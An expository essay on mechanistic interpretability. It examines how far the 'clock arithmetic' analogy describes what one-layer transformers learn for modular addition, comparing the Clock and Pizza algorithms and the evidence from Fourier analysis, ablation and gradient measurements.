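# When Clock Arithmetic and Other Taught Methods Describe What a Neural Network Computes

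## Clock arithmetic, trained networks and what an analogy claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that studies how trained neural networks reach their answers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. These algorithms are often familiar. Researchers have reported networks that add on a clock face and networks that carry the one. Each report draws an analogy between a method people learn at school and a process that arose when training set the numbers inside a network, without a programmer writing it. Arithmetic is a good place to examine these analogies because nobody disputes the right answers and the problems can be small enough to check every case.

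Much of this work uses modular addition, which is adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Anyone who reads a clock does this with modulus 12. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. This is written 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). Experimenters usually use a larger, prime modulus. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses 113 in its main experiment, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses 59. The numbers run from 0 to one below the modulus, so 0 replaces 12 at the top of the dial. With modulus 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems.

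### Five commitments of the clock

Zhong and colleagues describe the clock as a procedure that places the twelve numbers 30° apart on a circle, adds the angles of the two numbers, and finds the number at the resulting angle. For 10 + 3, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, and 30° is the mark for 1. As an account of what happens inside a machine, this procedure amounts to five separate claims. A network could satisfy some of them and violate others, and a measurement could show each one to be false.

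1. Numbers sit at equal steps around a circle whose length is the modulus. Each hour lies 30° past the one before, and twelve steps close the circle. A network that stored its numbers along a line, or in no order, would violate this.
2. Adding turns the hand, so angles add. Somewhere between the inputs and the answer there should be a state that encodes the summed angle.
3. The mark where the hand stops gives the answer. Candidates close to the final angle should score higher than candidates across the dial.
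4. One hand is enough. A network that needs several circles, and makes mistakes when only one of them is left, does not work like an ordinary clock in this respect.
5. The result does not depend on how far apart the two inputs are. Both 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 leave the hand at 1, although 7 and 6 are neighbours while 10 and 3 lie almost opposite each other. If a network scores the right answer much higher for one pair than for the other, something besides a turning hand is at work.

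The commitment to equal steps needs refining, because a dial can carry its numbers in an unfamiliar order and still add correctly. A circle has frequency *k* if adding 1 moves a number *k* steps around its *p* positions, where *p* is the modulus; the pattern then repeats with period *p*/*k*. An everyday clock has frequency 1. On a twelve-position dial of frequency 5, the number 1 sits at position 5, the number 3 at position 3 (fifteen steps, less a full turn) and the number 10 at position 2. Turning three positions on from position 2 leads to position 5, where 1 sits, so 10 + 3 = 1 still holds. Frequency 2 would not work by itself, since 1 and 7 would share a position. With a prime modulus, every frequency from 1 to *p* − 1 works because no two numbers share a position. In coordinates, the number *t* sits at the point (cos 2π*kt*/*p*, sin 2π*kt*/*p*), and the mechanism that researchers call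 the Clock algorithm works with these sines and cosines.

### The parts of a small network

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs match the right answers on a set of examples. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used in today's language models. Its input is a sequence of three symbols: the first number, the second number and an equals sign.

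Each number enters the network as a one-hot input, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the number. With modulus 12, the number 3 is a list of twelve entries with the 1 in the slot for 3. This format doesn't encode that 3 lies between 2 and 4, because any two of these lists differ by the same amount. So if the numbers are arranged in a circle inside the network, that arrangement comes from training.

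The network then looks up an embedding for each number, a vector of 128 values learned in training. Attention moves information between positions in the line. At the equals sign, it forms a weighted mix of the vectors at the two numbers, computing the weights from the symbols themselves. The result passes into the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a bank of 512 simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs using its own weights and applies ReLU, a rule that turns negative values into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without ReLU or the products that attention can form, the network could only add up separate contributions from the two inputs, and no choice of weights would solve modular addition. Finally, the network computes logits, one score for each candidate answer, and outputs the answer with the highest score. In a twelve-number version, the network would get 10 +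 3 right whenever the logit for 1 was the largest, however small the margin.

### Why correct answers do not settle the method

A network that answers all 144 addition problems on a twelve-hour clock might do the equivalent of turning the clock's hand. It could also add in the ordinary way and subtract 12 when the total is 12 or more, or look up each answer in a stored table. Researchers often separate such possibilities using a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who illustrated it with a supermarket cash register in his book *Vision* (1982).

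The top level is the function, meaning what the device computes and why. A cash register adds, and Marr derived the reason from what shoppers expect of a bill, which is enough to define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, splitting them into two piles leaves the total unchanged, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is the algorithm, which includes both the steps and the way the device represents numbers. A register may use ordinary digits, start from the rightmost column and carry when a column exceeds 9. The lowest level is the implementation, the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Marr pointed out that a child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as a register made of wires and transistors.

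Two programs can compute the same function with different algorithms, as sorting shows. Suppose both must put the list 4, 1, 3, 2 in order. One finds the smallest number, swaps it to the front, and repeats with what remains. The other cuts the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. The two programs return identical output for every list of numbers. After its first pass, the swapping program holds 1, 4, 3, 2, while the merging program, just before its last step, holds the two halves 1, 4 and 2, 3. If the 1 is changed to a 9 at those moments, the swapping program does not recheck the first position and returns 9, 2, 3, 4, while the merging program returns 2, 3, 9, 4. An observer could never tell the programs apart from their normal outputs, but can do so by interfering partway through sorting a single list. Each program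 could also have more than one implementation. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, likewise use sorting to illustrate Marr's levels, comparing code on a computer with a person arranging index cards.

Marr had noticed the same thing about brains. Different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. Marr and Tomaso Poggio had proposed two algorithms for matching the images from the left and right eye, both based on the same theory of what the matching must achieve. They dropped the first in favour of the second mainly because of evidence from human perception.

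There is still a strong temptation to infer an algorithm from good behaviour, which Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) warn against in the case of human reasoning in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*. People who behave as logic prescribes may not be applying rules of inference in their heads. Logic may only describe the problem they are solving, while some quite different process approximates the solution. Similarly, "This network does clock arithmetic" can describe either the function the network computes or how the network computes it. As a description of the function, it is true of any network that gets the sums right, whether or not the network uses anything like hands or a circle.

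The opposite mistake is to stay so close to the weights that nothing gets explained. Every network has what *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls a straightforward explanation, which is the complete trace of its calculation on a given input. The trace proves that the input leads to the output, but it is seldom concise or illuminating. The line between algorithm and implementation is also less sharp in a network than in a cash register, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cautions. One reason is that a network has no program stored apart from its weights. Disputes can arise because two groups describe the same network at different levels. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion over whether networks share a common solution to comparing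 descriptions made at different levels.

### Looking inside and interfering

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the available methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene in it.

Among the observing methods, Fourier analysis breaks a sequence of numbers into waves and measures the strength of each frequency. If one entry of the embedding repeats the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 three times as the input goes from 0 to 11, Fourier analysis finds a single wave of frequency 3. Principal components are the directions along which a cloud of vectors spreads out most. If twelve embeddings lie on a tilted ring in 128-dimensional space, the first two components pick out the plane of the ring, and a plot along them shows the ring face-on, like a clock dial. The fraction of variance explained is the share of a quantity's variation that a formula reproduces. If the measured values are 1, 2, 3,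 4 and the formula gives 1, 2, 3, 3, the squared error is 1 and the total squared deviation from the mean is 5, so the formula explains 80% of the variance. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's internal vectors, such as whether the first number was odd.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The same is true of a ring in a plot. A high fraction of variance explained can also mislead when two rival formulas give similar values over most inputs, so it is more useful to compare the formulas with each other.

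Interventions give more direct evidence about the steps a network uses. Ablation removes a component, or replaces its output with a constant, to see what the network can no longer do. For example, a researcher might set one neuron to zero and check whether 10 + 3 still gives 1. Activation patching takes three runs. The network first solves a clean problem, such as 10 + 3, and the researcher stores its internal values. It then solves an altered problem, 10 + 5, and answers 3. In the third run, it gets the altered problem again, but the researcher replaces one component's value with the one stored from the clean run. If the answer changes from 3 to 1, that component carries information about the second number.

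Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat interchange intervention as another name for patching. The term is most useful when a proposed algorithm predicts the effect of the swap. Suppose someone claims that a certain group of neurons holds the angle of the second number and nothing else. To test this, we can run 10 + 3 but give those neurons the values they have during 2 + 6. Under the clock algorithm, the network should then compute 10 + 6 and answer 4, which is the answer to neither of the original problems. The network is unlikely to match that prediction by luck, and formal accounts of implementing an algorithm rely heavily on such swaps. However, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that a change in the output does not by itself establish what a component is for. If removing a neuron spoils the answer to 10 + 3, that neuron might hold an angle, or it might only keep the values that reach the next step within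 their usual range.

### Analogies that hold in part

Measurements like these will rarely vindicate or refute a comparison all at once. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse supplied a vocabulary for the usual, mixed case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates with the old picture of a gas as a swarm of billiard balls. Balls and gas molecules both have mass, and shared properties of this kind make up the positive analogy. The balls are coloured and the molecules are not, which belongs to the negative analogy. Whether the two scatter off one another with the same cross section may be something nobody yet knows, and open questions of that sort form the neutral analogy. (The terms "positive" and "negative" analogy appear earlier, in Keynes's work of 1921, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013).)

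Much of the research then consists of finding out which neutral features are positive and which are negative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom. Its early success showed a real likeness to hydrogen, but its untested features turned out negative when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron. The clock's five commitments start out neutral for any newly trained network, and some may turn out positive and others negative.

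Some differences between a network and a clock matter more than others. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, lists among Hesse's conditions for a good argument from analogy that no essential feature of the source may belong to the negative part, which contains the known differences. A network with five hands still resembles a clock in an important way, but that is much harder to claim of a network that never adds angles. Bartha also distinguishes an analogy in the narrow sense, which is an explicit and precise list of similarities, from a metaphor, which conveys likeness in an evocative and open-ended way. The wording of "The network learned a clock" fits either one.

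The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained about this slide from a suggestive name to a conclusion. Programmers were giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. In a passage quoted by Mitchell (2021) in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, McDermott says that a researcher who does this is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and is the person most likely to be misled. He suggested calling the program's main loop G0034 instead, then trying to convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* repeats another of his examples, in which a program that stores "happiness is a state of mind" looks far less impressive once STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073. Mitchell found the same habit decades later in company statements that IBM's Watson "understands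 context" and in benchmarks named after the skill their makers hope to test.

A neural network's structures have no names until a researcher looks at a plot and writes "clock" or "carry" beside it. McDermott's renaming works on these names too. If we call the "clock" structure G0034, a ring of embeddings is still evidence that G0034 places numbers at equal steps around a circle. The ring doesn't show whether G0034 adds angles, reads the answer off the final angle, needs only a single hand, or ignores the distance between its inputs.

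## A small transformer that adds modulo 113

The best-known evidence that a network can add like a clock comes from a one-layer transformer Nanda and colleagues trained with modulus 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems, about 3,830, and kept the rest to test it. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training problems. After each epoch, the training procedure changed the weights to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113, about 4.7, while a confident and correct network has a loss near 0. The procedure also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss.

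By about epoch 1,400 the network had memorised its training problems, but it still failed on the others. Its accuracy on the other problems rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) ran the published weights from epoch 40,000 in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* and confirmed that the network gets all 12,769 problems right. It never trained on 70% of those problems, so it must use some general method. Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that finding the method took a week and a half of studying the weights and another week or two of refinement.

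### From two numbers to 113 scores

The method uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency *k*. On each circle, adding 1 turns the hand by the angle *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network adds *a* and *b* in four steps.

1. The embedding turns *a* into the pair cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*) and *b* into the pair cos(*wb*), sin(*wb*). These are the coordinates of the two numbers' marks on the dial.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply the coordinates in pairs and combine the products, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*). The results are the coordinates of a hand that has turned through both angles.
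3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*). This amounts to turning the hand back by the angle of *c* and checking how close it comes to 0. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and smaller for every other candidate.
4. The network adds up these cosines over all its circles, giving each circle a weight α. The logit of *c* is therefore roughly the sum of α*ₖ* cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) over the frequencies *k*.

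For example, 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. On the circle of frequency 14, the number 100 sits at position 44, because 14 × 100 = 1,400 leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 113. Likewise, 20 sits at position 54. The two positions add up to 98, which is the position of 7, because 14 × 7 = 98. In coordinates, the marks for 100 and 20 are (−0.77, 0.64) and (−0.99, 0.14), and the identities in step 2 combine them into (0.67, −0.74), the mark for 7.

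Nanda and colleagues called this procedure Fourier multiplication. Zhong and colleagues later gave it the name Clock algorithm.

Nanda explained on AXRP that the sines and cosines are easy for the network, because it never has to compute a sine for an arbitrary number. It needs only 113 stored values, and an embedding is a lookup table that can hold any 113 values. Step 3 is also easy, because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers that can be stored in the output weights, so the network only has to take a weighted sum. The hard part is step 2, where the network has to multiply a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*.

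### Why one hand is not enough

In principle, a single circle solves every problem, because the right answer always has the highest cosine, but the margin can be very small. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores cos(2π/113), a lead of about 0.0015. At frequency 35, the neighbour lies almost a third of the way round the circle, and the lead over that neighbour grows to about 1.37.

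However, a faster hand only changes which wrong candidate scores close to the correct one. Every frequency uses the same 113 positions but assigns them to the numbers in a different order. At frequency 35, the candidate that is 42 too high sits next to the correct one, because 35 × 42 = 1,470 is one more than 13 × 113. Its score is lower by the same 0.0015.

Using several circles together solves this, because the wrong answers closest to the correct one differ from circle to circle. The main network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives the cosine for some candidates on each circle, and each candidate's total if all five circles count equally.

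| Distance of candidate from right answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |
| 42 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.77 | −0.47 | 0.1 |

The candidate at distance 8 nearly coincides with the right answer on the circle of frequency 14 but is on the opposite side of the circle of frequency 35. The candidate at distance 16 is close to the right answer on three circles, but frequency 52 lowers its score. The right answer still beats this candidate, its strongest rival, by about 2.4, which is more than 1,500 times its lead over the nearest rival on any single circle.

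The size of the lead matters because the network converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating them. To make the right answer a thousand times as probable as the next most likely one, a network with one circle would have to multiply its cosine by about 4,500. With five equal circles, a factor of about 3 is enough. Weight decay penalizes large multipliers, so training favors using more than one circle.

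### Testing each step

If step 1 is right, the embedding should consist of a few pure waves. Nanda and colleagues ran a Fourier analysis on it and found appreciable strength at only six of the 56 distinct frequencies. The later layers use five of them, which the study calls the key frequencies. In an earlier write-up of the same work, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) identified the sixth as 31 but did not know why the neurons ignore it. An embedding with no special relation to waves would have shown roughly equal strength at every frequency. The concentration in six frequencies is good evidence for circles, though a network that averages the two points instead of adding their angles would start from the same circles.

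If step 2 is correct, the summed angle should exist somewhere inside the network. Nanda and colleagues looked for it by working backwards from the weights that connect the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. Those weights are almost entirely a sum of ten waves over the candidate answers, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with a remainder under 0.55% of the total size. Each wave has a matching direction among the neurons, which is a particular weighted sum of their outputs. The neurons' activity along each direction should then follow cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) or sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), and these formulas explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of its variance. The two products in the cosine identity should also have equal and opposite coefficients. These were 44.8 and −44.8 at frequency 41, and matched less closely at frequency 42, where they were 64.6 and −68.5.

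Most neurons also correspond to one circle. For 433 of the 512, a formula containing only sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activity with the fitted formulas, accuracy did not change and the loss rose by 3%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷.

Steps 3 and 4 together predict the logits. The Clock formula, with five adjustable weights, explained 95% of the variance in all 113 × 113 × 113 (about 1.4 million) logits. Replacing the real logits with the formula's values reduced the loss to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The lower loss is only limited evidence that the network uses the formula, because any formula that gives the right answers with a wide margin would also lower the loss.

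A stricter test is to delete parts of the network's own activity. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the neurons' activity that vary as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) at the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 77%. When they instead deleted those ten directions and kept everything else, it rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly. They also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss sharply, and removing any other did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. So the network depends on these five frequencies, and whatever else it computes is mostly noise.

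Nanda told AXRP that he made these deletions by running every problem through the network, recording the neurons' activity in one enormous table, and removing waves from the table, rather than altering an input or an early layer and letting the network continue. He called this "a kind of weird thing to do". The deletions show which patterns in the activity carry the answer, but they are not interchange interventions.

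The same measurements, made during training, also show that right answers do not reveal which method a network uses. Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies from the logits at successive stages and measured the loss on the training problems. Up to epoch 1,400 this made little difference, so the network was getting those problems right without the clock. Over the next 8,000 epochs, removing the frequencies raised the loss by a steadily growing amount, while the ordinary training loss stayed flat. The network was replacing one method with another while giving the same right answers. At epoch 9,400, when the circles were largely in place, Fuentes and colleagues still measured only 51% accuracy on the test problems. Nanda and colleagues attribute the final jump in accuracy to weight decay removing the memorised answers, which had been overriding the clock on unfamiliar problems.

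Four more training runs from different random starting weights each produced three or four key frequencies, though the frequencies differed from run to run. Networks with moduli 53 and 109 gave similar results. Nanda and colleagues concluded that every network they trained with weight decay used some variation of the algorithm if it generalised. The Clock formula fit some networks less well. A network trained on 80% of the problems used only two frequencies, and the formula explained just 63.9% of the variance in its logits. For some networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, the formula explained only 71% to 74%, and their embeddings were not concentrated on a few waves.

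### The multiplication

None of these tests isolates the multiplication in step 2. They show its inputs in the embedding and its results in the neurons, so the study's claim that the layers in between multiply is an inference.

Attention is one way to compute these products, because it multiplies a weight by a content, and both can depend on the inputs. The network has four attention units, called heads, and each head's weight varies as a wave of a single frequency. In two heads, the content varies at the same frequency as the weight, 35 in one and 52 in the other, so these heads produce the required products. The other two heads have opposite wave patterns that cancel, and together they only strengthen the embedding. No head computes the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42, so the neurons must do most of that multiplication.

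A neuron with ReLU can't multiply directly, but it can approximate a product. Nanda and Lieberum give an example in which ReLU(0.5 + cos *x* + cos *y*) is close to 0.71 + 0.695 cos *x* + 0.695 cos *y* + 0.43 cos *x* cos *y*. When both cosines are 1, the neuron outputs 2.5 and the formula gives 2.53. When both are −1, the neuron outputs 0 and the formula gives −0.25. Each neuron's output is therefore roughly the product plus several unwanted terms, and the output weights have to combine many neurons so that those terms cancel. Nanda and Lieberum found the use of ReLU very surprising and described the details as highly convoluted. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the 2023 study described what enters and leaves the MLP layer without explaining how the layer turns one into the other.

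Fuentes and colleagues have since compared the same network with exact multiplication. If we treat each point on a dial as a complex number, multiplying two points adds their angles. Under exact multiplication, if one input moves around a tiny circle while the other stays fixed, the output also moves around a tiny circle in the same direction. To test the network, they fed it points from each of its five circles, moved one point slightly, and followed the effect through the attention and MLP layers. The output typically traced an ellipse whose long axis was 1.9 to 2.6 times its short axis, depending on the frequency. It moved in the opposite direction at 1% of the sampled points for frequency 14 and 21% for frequency 42.

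So the network's operation is not multiplication in general, but it is much closer to multiplication than the untrained network's operation was. Its median distortion is 0.39, compared with 0.94 before training, on a scale where exact multiplication scores 0. Fuentes and colleagues consider their result consistent with the 2023 account. I think they are right, because that account never required the network to handle points that don't correspond to any number.

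### Is it clock arithmetic?

In the LessWrong post *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical 'naturalness'*, Spencer Becker-Kahn considered how natural this algorithm is. One reader replied in the comments that people teach modular arithmetic with a clock, and that the network does exactly clock arithmetic, apart from using multiple frequencies and the way it picks the highest score. The reader granted that the last step differs a little from looking at the mark under the hand, because the network works out how far back each candidate answer would have to turn the hand.

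Another commenter objected that a clock would be more like a rotation matrix than a set of waves. A rotation matrix is a two-by-two table of numbers that turns any point through a fixed angle. Its entries are the cosine and sine of that angle, with a minus sign on one of the sines. Multiplying two such matrices produces exactly the two identities in step 2, so the objection changes how the calculation is written more than what is calculated. The defender of the clock comparison agreed that the matrix was a better fit, but replied that the stored numbers are still the coordinates of an hour hand. The comparison is still slightly off, because adding 3 to 10 on a real clock treats 10 as a position and 3 as a turn, whereas the network stores both numbers as positions.

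Becker-Kahn's post argues that it is misleading to say the network receives the numbers *a* and *b*, because it receives one-hot lists, which identify each number without representing its size. A commenter added that the network could in principle have learned to arrange the numbers along a line.

When numbers are written as one-hot lists, modular addition is an operation called convolution. To find entry *t* of the result, we multiply entry *t* − *s* of the first list by entry *s* of the second for every position *s*, then add the products. If the modulus is 12 and the numbers are 10 and 3, the first list is 0 except at position 10 and the second is 0 except at position 3. The only nonzero product therefore has *s* = 3 and *t* − 3 = 10. This gives *t* = 13, which is 1 on the dial, so the result is the one-hot list for 1.

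Convolution mixes every entry with every other, but it becomes simple when we write each list as a sum of waves. The strength of each wave in the result is then the product of its strengths in the two lists. For one-hot lists, these strengths are points on a circle, and multiplying them adds their angles, as in step 2. The Fourier basis is essentially the only one that simplifies all convolutions at once, and Becker-Kahn thought this almost completely explained why it appears in the network.

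The argument explains why waves are convenient, but it leaves out two features of the network. The network uses only five frequencies, while a full convolution uses all 56. With equal weights, a full convolution would give the right answer a total of 56 and every other candidate exactly −0.5. The argument also assumes the multiplication without explaining it.

Rohin Shah raised a different objection. Ordinary addition, without wraparound, is also a convolution of one-hot lists, yet Shah thought it plausible that a network trained on it would turn each list back into a magnitude and add the magnitudes. If so, being a convolution is not enough to produce waves, and the wraparound is much of the reason they appear. Becker-Kahn answered that the two tasks are hard to separate, since addition modulo 113 is the same as ordinary addition when no sum exceeds 112. Shah agreed but said this supported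 the objection, because there was some evidence that networks trained only on such sums learn a different representation. On this view, the network learns a circle because of problems like 100 + 20 = 7, which a straight line can't solve without an extra step that subtracts 113.

Another commenter complained that the explanation had come nine and a half months after the discovery, and compared it to a professor who needs ten minutes of thought before declaring a step trivial. The commenter said that predicting a network's algorithm in advance would have been far more impressive. Becker-Kahn replied that mathematics often has to start from phenomena already observed, and the commenter largely accepted this. Nanda's account supports both sides. He told AXRP that the algorithm was "emphatically not obvious in foresight", but also that he knew a DeepMind researcher who had come up with it independently.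 The dispute is about how surprised we should be, while the case that this network uses the algorithm rests on the measurements.

### The five commitments

The first commitment, equal steps around a circle, holds for all five dials. Each dial returns to its starting point after 113 equal steps, although none has the numbers in their usual order.

The second claim, that the angles add, is true of the result the network reaches. The network has a state that encodes the summed angle, and it fails without that state. The 2023 study did not settle how the layers produce it.

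The third commitment, that candidates near the final angle score higher, holds on each dial separately, but it fails for the combined score if "near" means near in ordinary counting. With equal weights, an answer off by 1 has a total score of −2.0, while one off by 16 has a total of 2.6. People who misread a clock are usually off by an hour, but nothing in this network makes being off by 1 the most likely mistake.

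The fourth claim, that one hand is enough, is false. Each of the five circles affects the loss, because a single circle gives the correct answer only a small lead. The clock's defender on LessWrong had already conceded this exception.

The fifth is that the distance between the two inputs makes no difference. The Clock formula contains *a* + *b* but not *a* − *b*, so its 95% fit to the logits supports this. But the remaining 5% could include a systematic error, and Nanda and colleagues did not check whether the score of the right answer changes with the distance between the inputs.

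## A network that averages instead of turning the hand

Zhong and colleagues checked this by training two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Both learned to add correctly and arranged the numbers in circles. In one network, as the clock comparison requires, the score of the right answer depends little on the distance between the inputs. In the other, that distance almost determines the score. They concluded that this second network averages the two inputs' points on the circle instead of turning a hand, and finds the answer from the position of the midpoint. They named this procedure the Pizza algorithm.

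### Two networks with the same circles

Both networks have embeddings of 128 values, four attention heads and 512 neurons, like the network that adds modulo 113. Zhong and colleagues trained them on 80% of the 3,481 possible problems for 20,000 epochs. They left out the equals sign, so each network gives its answer at the position of the second number. Putting the sign back made little difference in later runs.

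The two networks differ only in their attention. Model B has ordinary attention. Model A fixes every attention weight at 1, so its attention layer can add the two numbers' vectors but can't multiply one by the other. Apart from a direct path that carries the second number's embedding forward, the rest of Model A's computation depends only on the sum of the two embeddings.

To confirm that both networks use circles, Zhong and colleagues measured the embeddings' circularity, which is how closely each of the first four principal components follows a single wave. Pure waves would score 100%, and both networks scored about 99.8%. Since the Clock and the Pizza both start from circles, evidence that distinguishes them has to come from later steps.

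### From the midpoint to the answer

The Pizza algorithm rests on two identities for adding cosines and sines: cos *x* + cos *y* = 2 cos((*x* − *y*)/2) cos((*x* + *y*)/2), and sin *x* + sin *y* = 2 cos((*x* − *y*)/2) sin((*x* + *y*)/2). If the numbers *a* and *b* sit at the angles *x* = *wa* and *y* = *wb*, half of each sum gives a coordinate of their midpoint. The midpoint is therefore

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

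The part in brackets is a point on the circle at half the summed angle. Multiplying by the cosine in front moves that point towards the centre, or through it to the opposite side if the cosine is negative. On a twelve-hour clock, with angles measured clockwise from the top, this gives the following midpoints.

| Problem | Answer | Angle between the two marks | Midpoint's distance from centre | Midpoint's direction |
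|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 30° | 0.97 | 195° |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 90° | 0.71 | 195° |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 150° | 0.26 | 15° |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 180° | 0 | none |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | 180° | 0 | none |

The three problems with the answer 1 have midpoints on a single line through the centre, from 15° to 195°. Every other answer has its own line, 15° from the next. The points closest to a given line form two thin slices on opposite sides of the disc, so a twelve-hour pizza has 24 slices, two for each answer. A network can get the answer by identifying which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

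It can do this by doubling the angle. Twice 15° is 30°, the mark for 1, and twice 195° is 390°, which is also 30° after a full turn. Doubling requires an operation that gives the same result for a point and the point directly opposite it on the circle, as taking absolute values does. For any angle *t*, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| stays within 0.17 of cos 2*t*. Two ReLU units can produce an absolute value, because |*z*| = ReLU(*z*) + ReLU(−*z*). Trained networks combine many more terms, in a way that Yip and colleagues later described as numerical integration.

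After the doubling, the network holds the point (cos *w*(*a* + *b*), sin *w*(*a* + *b*)) multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. The output weights compare this with the mark for each candidate *c*, as they do in the Clock algorithm, and the logit is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The Clock's logit is the second factor alone. The first factor depends on the distance between the inputs and is a drawback of averaging. Zhong and colleagues proved that any combination of cos *x*, sin *x*, cos *y* and sin *y* that treats *x* and *y* alike equals cos((*x* − *y*)/2) times some function of *x* + *y*. So on a single circle, the first factor appears however the network weights the averaged coordinates. They therefore identify the Pizza by the pattern in its logits, whatever arrangement of neurons produces it.

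### The trouble with opposite numbers

On the twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. After averaging, no later step can distinguish the two problems, and every candidate answer gets a logit of 0. This happens in 12 of the 144 problems on this clock. A person who adds by turning the hand finds 1 + 7 no harder than 7 + 6.

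With modulus 59, no two positions are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and for these the distance factor drops to 0.027. The right answer scores about 0.0057 higher than the nearest other answer on the circle when both inputs are the same number, but only about 0.00015 higher when they are almost opposite. Small errors elsewhere in the network can easily outweigh that smaller difference.

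Having several circles therefore helps a Pizza network even more than it helps a Clock network. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For the problem 30 + 4, the inputs are almost opposite each other on the circle of frequency 17, where the factor is 0.03. The factor is 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two circles, so they can still give a usable answer.

### Gradients and distances

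One way to tell the algorithms apart is to compare the gradients for the two numbers' embeddings. Each gradient gives the direction of the small change to that embedding that raises a candidate answer's score fastest. Suppose a clock network is adding 10 and 3, and the candidate is 2. The gradient for the first number points towards the mark for 11, because 11 + 3 = 2 on the clock. The gradient for the second points towards the mark for 4, because 10 + 4 = 2. A Pizza network uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the same small change to either one has the same effect on the score, and the two gradients are identical.

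Zhong and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and averaged it over 100 random combinations of inputs and candidate. This average, which they called gradient symmetricity, was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B. No one could have predicted this difference from the circles alone, because the gradient depends on how the network combines the two points after storing them.

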